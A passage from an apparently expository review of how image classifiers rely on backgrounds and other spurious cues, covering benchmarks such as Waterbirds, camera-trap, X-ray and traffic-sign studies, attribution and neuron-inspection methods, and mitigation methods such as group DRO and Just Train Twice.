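Ghosal and colleagues found that the small and base transformers outperformed every convolutional network after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but all three transformers did worse than every convolutional network after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. They suggest that convolution helps when data is scarce because it builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which a transformer has to learn from examples.

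The ImageNet-21k results are the fairer comparison, since both families were pretrained on the same images. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k, called DeiT, were also trained with different data augmentation, so the smaller dataset may not be the only reason for their low scores.

Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both water and land and checked whether the network gave the same answer. The base transformer gave the same answer for 93.9% of pairs and the largest BiT network for 92.9%. This one-point gap is much smaller than the nine-point gap in worst-group accuracy, so the transformer's advantage seems to lie mostly in the hardest group.

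ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows some design choices from transformers, nearly matches the base transformer in the worst group too. Izmailov and colleagues pretrained a large version on ImageNet-22k, another name for the larger ImageNet, and then on ImageNet-1k. With standard training, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9%, compared with 89.3% for the base transformer. Refitting the last layer raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 97.2%. The comparison isn't matched for size, because ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as the base transformer. But across 78 networks, Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers.

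Roder and Schweighofer found that a vision transformer did worse than a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 63.1% for the transformer and 74.9% for the ResNet. When they removed all minority images from the training set, it was 21.4% and 33.4%. They adapted the ResNet's settings to the transformer with a general recipe instead of tuning them again, so the comparison may be unfair to the transformer. On ImageNet-OOC1k, all 35 networks, whatever their design, lost accuracy as backgrounds became less related to the object. There is little evidence that replacing convolution with attention is enough to make a network less dependent on backgrounds.

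### Texture and local shape

Much natural scenery, such as grass, water and foliage, consists of repeated patterns, so a network that relies more on texture than on shape might be especially likely to use the background. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this reliance on texture with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories.

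Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

This preference depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. They also trained a BagNet restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones when it was trained on those instead. Ordinary ImageNet labels are thus largely predictable from tiny patches, so a network can greatly reduce its training loss without learning the shapes of whole objects.

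*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests exaggerate the preference. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore receives texture evidence from the whole image but shape evidence only from the object. The textures also contained pieces of shape, such as chair parts in a "chair" texture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

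Burgert and colleagues removed or weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories, rather than making shape and texture compete. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

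| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

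Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The clearest evidence about architecture comes from the two ResNet-50s, which have the same design but were trained differently. Modern training, with more augmentation and longer schedules, raised the accuracy retained without local shape from 28% to 62%, about the same as for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still retained less than 25% despite modern training.

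The evidence that local shape matters more than texture is weaker, because the two manipulations differed in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp new edges. The two studies can both be right, because a network may follow one cue when the two conflict but perform worse when the other is removed.

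Filters for texture, such as ripples, and filters for local shape, such as the edge of a leaf, can both respond to scenery. A network that required several parts in the right arrangement would probably find fewer false matches there. Neither study measured reliance on backgrounds, though, and a network that prefers shape could still rely on them, for example by using the shape of the fingers holding a tench.

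### Adversarial training

Noise tests on RIVAL10 suggested that adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading pixel changes, shifts a classifier's reliance from the object towards the background, contrary to what we might expect. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation based on the limit placed on the attacker's pixel changes.

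Take a linear model with weights $\theta$, and an attacker who can change the input by at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. The attacker can shift the model's output by at most

$$\epsilon \, \|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Adversarial training penalises this shift, so it favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_q$ even if they fit the data slightly less well.

An $\ell_2$ attack limits the total squared change, so $q = 2$. Suppose a core feature and a background feature both equal the label. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 1/2. The output is the same, but the largest possible shift falls from $\epsilon$ to $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/4}\,\epsilon \approx 0.71\epsilon$ when the model uses both, because the attacker has to spread the allowed change over two features.

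For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which limits the change to each input value separately, $q = 1$. Both solutions then allow a shift of $\epsilon$, so adding the background has no advantage. If the background feature is twice as strong as the core feature, a weight of 1/2 on the background alone gives the same output and halves the shift. The theory therefore predicts that $\ell_2$ training generally increases reliance on spurious features, but that $\ell_\infty$ training does so only when those features are stronger than the core ones.

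Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet-9, they measured how much accuracy fell when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones. It fell more than with standard training for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. A ResNet-50 trained against strong $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard network. On Waterbirds, they froze the networks and trained only a new last layer. The accuracy gap between majority and minority groups was larger than with standard training for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

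Lower overall accuracy could explain some of this, since adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images and less accurate networks tend to have larger background gaps. Moayeri and colleagues therefore compared results on blurred or noisy images, which keep the link between object and background intact, with results on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual settings. On the blurred and noisy images, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy roughly in proportion to their lower ImageNet accuracy, but on ObjectNet they lost more. This supports the explanation that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, although ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

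In another experiment, researchers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a faint colour tint that was linked to the class. A stronger link made the network more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the link. A spurious feature can thus help a network resist small pixel changes while making it vulnerable to a change of setting. Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training on ImageNet-9 and found that it did not reduce the background gap.

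### Zero-shot tests of large models

Large models trained on images and text can classify pictures without training on the task's own images, which is called *zero-shot* classification. CLIP, for example, compares a picture with the name of each class and chooses the closest match. Such a model never learns the link between birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set, so any reliance on the background must come from its earlier training or from the wording of the task.

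Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for a large version of CLIP, 38.0% for SAM 3, which outlines objects that match a phrase, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. All three did worse than a ResNet-50 with standard training (74.9%). The Qwen3-VL prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and they report that the model did much worse without it, so the model could evidently extract information about the bird that it didn't use by default.

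CLIP did much better on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% across the benchmark's six tasks, and it beat the ResNet-50 with standard training on five of them. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to the lack of a strong link between these breeds and particular backgrounds.

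The class names may also have mattered. The word "corgi" often appears in captions but "landbird" seldom does, and "waterbird" contains "water", which also describes the scene. CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 60.0%, below the 78% that always answering "landbird" would give, so it evidently had trouble with the task itself as well as with misleading backgrounds.

The result also depends on the version of CLIP and the test procedure. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's original CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land, and 99.1% of landbirds over land and 90.5% over water. The background still had a clear effect, but the worst-group accuracy of 70.1% is more than twice the 31.5% that Roder and Schweighofer found.

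#### CounterAnimal and the choice of test images

Researchers have usually built background tests around the mistakes of ImageNet-trained networks, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore created CounterAnimal to look for spurious features that affect CLIP. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, grouped by whether their backgrounds are common or uncommon.

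CLIP models with different architectures and training data did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, though larger models and better training data helped. Wang and colleagues found that these backgrounds had only a limited effect on ImageNet-trained networks. They also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective provides no additional protection against spurious features.

However, the comparison with ImageNet networks may be biased in the other direction. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), CounterAnimal's split into easy and hard images was based on CLIP's own accuracy. Choosing images on which one model fails tends to make that model look worse than others.

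Agarwal and colleagues also question whether the backgrounds cause the failures. They divided each image into regions with similar content, hid one region at a time from CLIP's attention and measured how much the match with the predicted class weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly in the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but background-driven errors made up almost the same share of the errors in each group, 6.23% and 7.26%. They can therefore account for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

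This method probably misses some of the background's influence. Grassland could change a close decision from "jaguar" to "cheetah" even if most of the evidence for "cheetah" comes from the cat. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the criticism with a different method, masking out the background before classification. For two large CLIP models, the differences between common and uncommon images stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without the mask. Something other than the visible background, such as the animals' poses, must explain much of the difference for these models.

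Agarwal and colleagues controlled the background directly by using an image-editing model to place objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. The accuracy of a medium-sized CLIP model fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The average may overstate the effect of backgrounds because, unlike the background gap, it compares edited images with unedited ones.

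Other evidence favours CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell true members of an ImageNet class from images that only contained something associated with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers on this test, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. It did worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text. Learning from language can therefore reduce reliance on some shortcuts but introduce others that depend on words.

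## How is background reliance found in wildlife, medical, farm and driving images?

Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 let researchers change the background while keeping the object, but most practical datasets don't. A collection of wildlife photographs or X-rays usually has one label per image and no record of what the backgrounds have in common. Tests for background reliance are therefore less direct, and each can miss it or detect it where there is none.

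### Camera traps: testing at new locations

A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. It records the same scene thousands of times, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background helps predict the label. If most pictures from one site show coyotes, a network can label most of them correctly by recognising a bush in the corner.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten sites, then tested it at those sites and nine new ones. At the training sites, they used pictures from even days for training and from odd days for testing, so both sets covered the same seasons.

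| Input | Error at training sites | Error at new sites | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 points (115%) |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 points (140%) |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the percentage-point gap in error between familiar and new sites, but the error was still more than twice as high at new sites. The rectangular crops kept a little scenery. The sites also differed in lighting, camera angle and type of flash, which change how the animal looks. Testing at new locations therefore measures the combined effect of all differences between sites, not only reliance on backgrounds.

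The training sites and the new sites had a similar overall mix of species, so differences in species mix probably do not explain the gap. They could explain a gap between distant regions. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the loss of accuracy in new regions partly to species that were absent from the training images.

The ability to detect animals carried over to new sites better than the ability to name them. A detector that used the short burst of pictures a camera takes each time scored about 85% at both old and new sites. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), many camera-trap systems now use a detector to find the animal and a classifier to name it from the cropped image. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found in *To crop or not to crop* that this two-step method raised the average F1 score, which reflects both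 missed animals and false alarms, by around 25% on a very large dataset. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) still recommends testing a model at unseen sites before using it.

Such a test can miss changes at a single site, where plants grow, seasons change and animals migrate. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 camera traps over time. They further trained BioCLIP 2, a large model that already recognises many species, on each site's past images. In 20 representative traps, this lowered average accuracy on the next period's images from 75.8% to 53.2%.

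Changing backgrounds are only part of the reason. The two most common species made up about 71% of the images at an average trap, so the model had few examples of the others. Even when Jeon and colleagues trained on images from every period, ordinary training left the model worse than the original at 214 of the 546 traps. Methods designed for scarce and unbalanced data raised accuracy in the 20 traps to 82.2% with training on past images only, and to 90.4% with training on images from all periods. The remaining gap of about eight points is a better indication of how much accuracy is lost to change over time, although it reflects changes in species as well as scenery.

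### Jaguars: removing the animal

Some wildlife projects need to identify the individual animal in a photograph. A jaguar's coat pattern is unique, but a network may match two photographs because they show the same riverbank. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured this with photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal. For each of 371 test photographs, a network ranked the other 370 by similarity. The network's score, mean average precision, is 1 if the other photographs of the same jaguar come first for every photograph.

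They repeated the test with the jaguar cut out on its own and with the background alone, and defined

$$\text{background ratio} = \frac{\text{score on backgrounds alone}}{\text{score on jaguars alone}}$$

To avoid leaving a jaguar-shaped hole in the background, they filled it with plausible scenery using an image-generating model.

| Network | Training images | Score on whole photographs | Background ratio |
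|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | Wildlife | 0.297 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3 transformer | General, without labels | 0.298 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.218 | 0.90 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | Larger ImageNet | 0.210 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet | 0.200 | 1.03 |
| I-JEPA transformer | ImageNet, without labels | 0.238 | 1.17 |

EfficientNetV2-M matched photographs about as well from the background as from the jaguar. MiewID-MSv2 has the same architecture but was trained on wildlife images, and its ratio of background to jaguar performance was half as high. This fits the evidence from Waterbirds that pretraining affects background reliance more than architecture does.

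The ratio shows how much a general-purpose representation reveals about each part of the image. It does not show a shortcut learned from the jaguar photographs, because none of these networks had trained on them. The ratio can also be high because a network is poor at recognising jaguars. A network that scores 0.15 on backgrounds has a ratio of 1 if it scores 0.15 on jaguars, but 0.5 if it scores 0.30.

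The choice of test photographs may raise the ratio further. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing the cut-out jaguars, so two photographs from the same encounter could both remain if the jaguar had moved, even if the background was almost identical.

A network can have a low ratio and still use the coat incorrectly. A jaguar's left and right sides have different patterns, so a mirrored photograph shows an animal that does not exist. Yet EVA-02, a transformer with a ratio of 0.66, gave photographs and their mirror images almost identical representations.

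### Chest X-rays: predicting the hospital

In an X-ray, the misleading cue may be invisible to a doctor. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) summarises two well-known cases. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a convolutional network could identify, with almost perfect accuracy, the hospital that had produced a chest X-ray. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so this information affected the network's pneumonia predictions. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 detectors relied on features other than signs of lung disease, such as the marker that labels the left or right side of the body, and did worse at other hospitals.

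A classifier can detect pneumonia better than chance using only the hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of the images from one and 2% from the other show pneumonia. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a rule picks the image from the hospital with the higher rate, or picks at random if both come from the same hospital. It is right 76% of the time overall, but does no better than chance within either hospital. Testing each hospital separately can therefore expose a shortcut that the combined score hides.

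The hospital can be predicted from the image, but a network trained to detect pneumonia might ignore that cue. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two ResNet-50s to detect fluid around the lungs, one on images in which the patient's sex almost always matched the diagnosis and one on balanced images. The first had a worst-group accuracy of only 26%, and the second did much better. But a linear classifier could predict sex about equally well from either network's representation, ranking a random male image above a random female one about 92% of the time for the first network and 91% for the second. A test for decodable cues alone would therefore flag both networks.

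Testing at a new hospital measures actual performance, but as with testing at a new camera site, a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause. The patients, the equipment and the way doctors assign labels can all differ.

### Farm images: classifying patches without the object

Another test gives the network a small piece of the image with no object in it. If the network still classifies it correctly, the piece must contain some other clue. Lior Shamir and colleagues used this test on object-recognition benchmarks and found that networks classified apparently blank patches with accuracy well above chance. Dalal and colleagues cite a study of 13 cancer datasets in which networks classified background regions with up to 93% accuracy.

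An earlier study that Dalal and colleagues build on applied the test to eight farm and plant datasets. It trained four kinds of convolutional network on whole images, then tested them on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the corners and centre, enlarged to the networks' usual input size.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance accuracy | Accuracy on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50% | 85.6–92.4% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 51.3–55.0% |
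| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50% | 58.4–80.6% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20% | 16.0–55.8% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 11.4–22.8% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 9.1–19.1% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 2.0–7.1% |
| Oxford-102 Flowers | 102 | 1.0% | 0.6–3.9% |

Some of these margins are misleading because "chance" here assumes classes of equal size. About half of the DeepWeeds images show none of the dataset's eight target weeds. A network that answered "no target weed" for every patch would be about 50% accurate, close to the reported figures, without using anything in the patch. The accuracy of always choosing the most common class would be a better baseline. Dalal and colleagues attribute part of the above-chance results, but not all, to class imbalance.

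The centre patch sometimes shows part of the plant, and a corner patch may too if the image is a close-up of leaves. Even when a patch contains no plant, a classifier might predict the label from lighting or camera noise rather than scenery.

Low accuracy on patches is also hard to interpret. An enlarged 20-pixel square looks unlike anything in the training set, so the network may fail to recognise scenery that it uses in a whole photograph. The networks in the table had only 9% to 19% accuracy on PlantVillage. However, Dalal and colleagues cite another study in which a model trained on just eight background pixels was 49% accurate, when chance accuracy in that study's version of the task was 2.6%. As with the ImageNet photographs without objects, training on backgrounds alone shows how much information they contain, but doesn't show how much of it an ordinary network uses.

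### Traffic signs: maps of pixel importance

A heat map of pixel importance shows which parts of an image contributed most to a network's answer. One kind follows from the formula by Zhou and colleagues that writes the class score as a sum over positions. The amount that each position adds to the sum is its importance. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, extends this to networks with other kinds of final layer:

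$$h_c(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_{c,k}\, r_k(p)\Big), \qquad a_{c,k} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial\, \text{score}(c)}{\partial r_k(p)}$$

Here $r_k(p)$ is again the response of filter $k$ at position $p$, and $P$ is the number of positions. The weight $a_{c,k}$ measures how much the score of class $c$ would rise if the filter responded slightly more strongly. The map is brightest where filters that support the class respond strongly.

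Kernel SHAP divides the image into regions, hides many different combinations of them and records how the score changes. It then estimates a contribution for each region so that the contributions add up to the score. It does not need access to the filters.

People often judge a classifier sound if the image regions most important to its decision lie on the object, and suspect a shortcut if they lie on the background. Some training methods penalise importance on the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated traffic signs. In half of their datasets, each sign appeared in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other half, they chose the surroundings at random. They also varied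 the camera angle, which gave six datasets, each with 82 kinds of sign.

The table shows results for signs seen from the front. The importance columns give the approximate share of total importance that fell on the sign in images with the usual surroundings.

| Network | Surroundings in training | On sign, Kernel SHAP | On sign, Grad-CAM | Accuracy, usual surroundings | Accuracy, random surroundings |
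|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Random | 65.9% | 54.7% | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Usual | 63.3% | 58.7% | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Random | 63.7% | 81.5% | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Usual | 61.9% | 68.7% | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 74.2% | 91.9% | 99.81% | 99.77% |
| ResNet-50 | Usual | 73.1% | 90.4% | 99.83% | 99.74% |

According to Kernel SHAP, all three networks gave slightly more importance to the background when the background predicted the sign. They were also slightly more accurate in the usual surroundings and slightly less accurate in random ones. The maps therefore reflected a real difference, but giving the background more importance did not mean lower accuracy on ordinary images.

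The maps also put a quarter to a third of the importance outside the sign when the surroundings in training were unrelated to the label, so importance there is not evidence of a shortcut. One likely reason for it is that a network has to compare a sign with its surroundings to see whether it is round or triangular. When Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small only on triangular signs, the share of importance on those signs rose from 58% to 66%. This change was larger than any difference measured with Kernel SHAP between usual and random surroundings.

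The choice of attribution method mattered even more. For the same ResNet-50, the share of importance on the sign was 74% with Kernel SHAP and 92% with Grad-CAM. For ConvNeXt-Small, which kind of training led to more importance on the background depended on the method. Using smaller regions in Kernel SHAP also lowered the share on the sign. A fixed percentage therefore cannot separate sound classifiers from unsound ones.

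The surroundings in this experiment were a weak clue that could at best distinguish town signs from country signs, and the networks could already recognize almost every sign. A background that identified the class, or signs that were harder to recognize, might have produced much larger differences in importance and accuracy.

Heat maps can also miss reliance on the background. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a map centred on a sofa even though the lakeside around it influenced the prediction. The map shows where a deep filter responded, but the filter also responds to the sofa's surroundings, so the evidence may have come from there.

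### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

Looking at heat maps one at a time makes it easy to pick striking examples. Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, combines the maps from a whole test set. It compares three networks: the one under examination, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected cue.

1. For each network and each test image, compute a heat map and divide it into regions.
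2. Rank the regions of each image by importance, and take the median rank of each region over all images.
3. Use the reference network's ranks to predict the ranks of the other two networks, and keep only the differences from these predictions.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences.

The result is called a partial correlation. It is high if the network being examined gives more importance than the reference does to the regions that help predict the cue.

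Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on cues related to sex and gender, not on backgrounds. In one training set of 10,000 faces, hair colour matched gender in all but 50 images. The partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96 for the faces and 0.91 for the chest X-rays. As they added images that broke the link, the correlation became negative for faces and approached zero for X-rays, while worst-group accuracy rose.

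They also tested whether the regions OSCAR identified affected the network's answers. When they reduced the influence of the suspicious regions in faces and increased that of the others, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. Moving the same pattern of weights to other parts of the image left this accuracy at 21% on average. For X-rays, the correct pattern raised it only from 26% to 30%, perhaps because signs of sex are spread over much of the image. The evidence that OSCAR finds the regions responsible is therefore stronger for faces than for X-rays.

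OSCAR needs labels for the suspected cue, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of. The images must also line up, as cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do. In camera-trap pictures the animal can be anywhere, so a rank for the top left corner would mean little. Because OSCAR averages over the dataset, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. It would also produce a false alarm if two networks used the same region for different reasons.

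### Looking for spurious features in single neurons

Inspecting a network's neurons can reveal cues that nobody suspected. Singla and Feizi did this for ImageNet in *Salient ImageNet* (2022). For each class, they looked at the last layer before the class scores and selected the neurons that contributed most to that class's score. They showed people the images that activated each neuron most strongly, with a heat map of where it responded, and asked whether the highlighted part belonged to the object. Features that did not belong to the object counted as spurious, such as fingers for the class "Band-Aid". They then used the neurons' heat maps to mark the same features in many more images without further human work. They found that several standard ImageNet networks relied heavily on spurious features.

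The search for spurious features used neurons from an adversarially trained network because its features are easier for people to recognise. Since adversarial training tends to increase reliance on backgrounds, some of the spurious features it found may matter less to an ordinary network. The search can also miss a feature that is spread over many neurons, or one that people don't recognise in the example images.

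Neuhaus and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) by inspecting combinations of neurons. They also collected images that contained a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If a network classifies such an image as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is enough to cause the error. This is stronger evidence than a person's judgement that a neuron responds to feeders.

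Dalal and colleagues tried to describe neurons automatically, using patches from five of the farm and plant datasets. For each neuron, they collected one set of patches that produced at least 80% of its maximum response and another that produced some response but at most 20%. They measured properties of every patch, such as edge strength and texture coarseness, and divided each measurement into ranges. A program then searched for a logical rule that separated the two sets, such as "edge strength lies in this range". They counted the rule as valid if held-out patches that fitted it activated the neuron clearly more than held-out patches that didn't.

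Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of visual property, 27.4% passed. The share averaged 40% in middle layers and 12% in the deepest ones. Rules about edges passed most often, at 64.5%, followed by rules about two kinds of texture measurement. These rules describe simple patterns, so they cannot be used to tell whether a neuron responds to soil, a shadow or a leaf.

A higher share of valid rules also did not mean higher accuracy on patches. The share was 19% for Cassava, where patch accuracy reached 56%, and 28% for the flower dataset, where patch accuracy never exceeded 4%. Evidently, many of a network's neurons can respond to background patterns in a describable way even when the network cannot identify the class from those patterns.

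## Which training methods reduce background reliance, and what does each require?

Methods that reduce background reliance need some information beyond the class labels. Some need training images that break the usual link between object and background (minority images), and give those images more influence. Others need information about which pixels belong to the object, to place it on new backgrounds. On Waterbirds, both approaches can raise worst-group accuracy from about 75% to more than 90%. But when Roder and Schweighofer removed all minority images from the training set, only the methods that used the object's location did better than standard training.

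### Giving minority images more influence

#### Group distributionally robust optimisation

In standard training on Waterbirds, the 240 minority images have only 5% of the weight in the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, a method called *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO):

$$\min_W \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(y_i f(x_i; W)\big)$$

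$n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The group of 56 waterbirds on land now counts as much as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm raises a group's weight while that group's loss is high.

Suppose a network uses only the background, with a margin of 2.94, the value that minimises the average loss when background and label agree in 95% of images. Its average loss falls from 0.69 before training to 0.20, but its loss in the minority groups rises from 0.69 to 2.99. Learning the background therefore lowers the standard objective but raises the group DRO objective.

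This advantage can disappear in a large network, which can fit every training image by memorising some of them. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the maximum group loss is about as small as the average. With ordinary settings, group DRO classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but its worst-group accuracy on test images was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. On CelebA, a face dataset where gender predicts hair colour, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

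Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO works much better if the network can't fit the training set perfectly. Making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, and stopping training early raised it to 86.0%. With standard training, the same changes lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3% and 6.7%, respectively. A network that can't fit every image will misclassify some, and minimising the average loss favours errors in the smallest groups.

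Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and the user chooses the constant $C$. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the smaller group's loss further.

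Group DRO also requires a group label for every training image. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) notes this requirement and the risk of overfitting small groups, and instead trains the earlier layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. This fits the earlier finding that refitting the last layer works slightly better on images the network has not memorised.

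#### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the group labels on training images with a network's own mistakes. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Train a new network, showing it each image in the error set many times per epoch and every other image once.

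Early in training, a network tends to follow the background, so many of its mistakes are on images whose background is unusual for their class. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. A second network, trained with extra weight on the first network's mistakes, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. Its average accuracy was 93.3%, four percentage points lower than with standard training.

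However, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are not minority images because the background agrees with the label. They attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds in the training set. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two classes. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a simpler approach, which balances the classes and then uses standard training.

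The number of images from each group in the error set matters more than which images they are. Replacing every image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Frequent updates did more harm, with worst-group accuracy at 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set every ten epochs and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50.

The main objection to Just Train Twice is that it still needs some group labels. The user has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the error set. Liu and colleagues made these choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on test images fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of standard training. About 120 validation images with group labels were enough to avoid this loss, but with about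 60, worst-group accuracy was 76.0%. Labelling 120 images takes little work, but the user must already suspect that the background is the problem to know which groups to label.

#### Progressive data expansion

Deng and colleagues based their method, *progressive data expansion*, on the growth rule from their patch model, in which the growth of the background feature contains the factor $2\alpha - 1$. This factor is zero when background and label agree in half of the images, because the contributions from majority and minority images then cancel.

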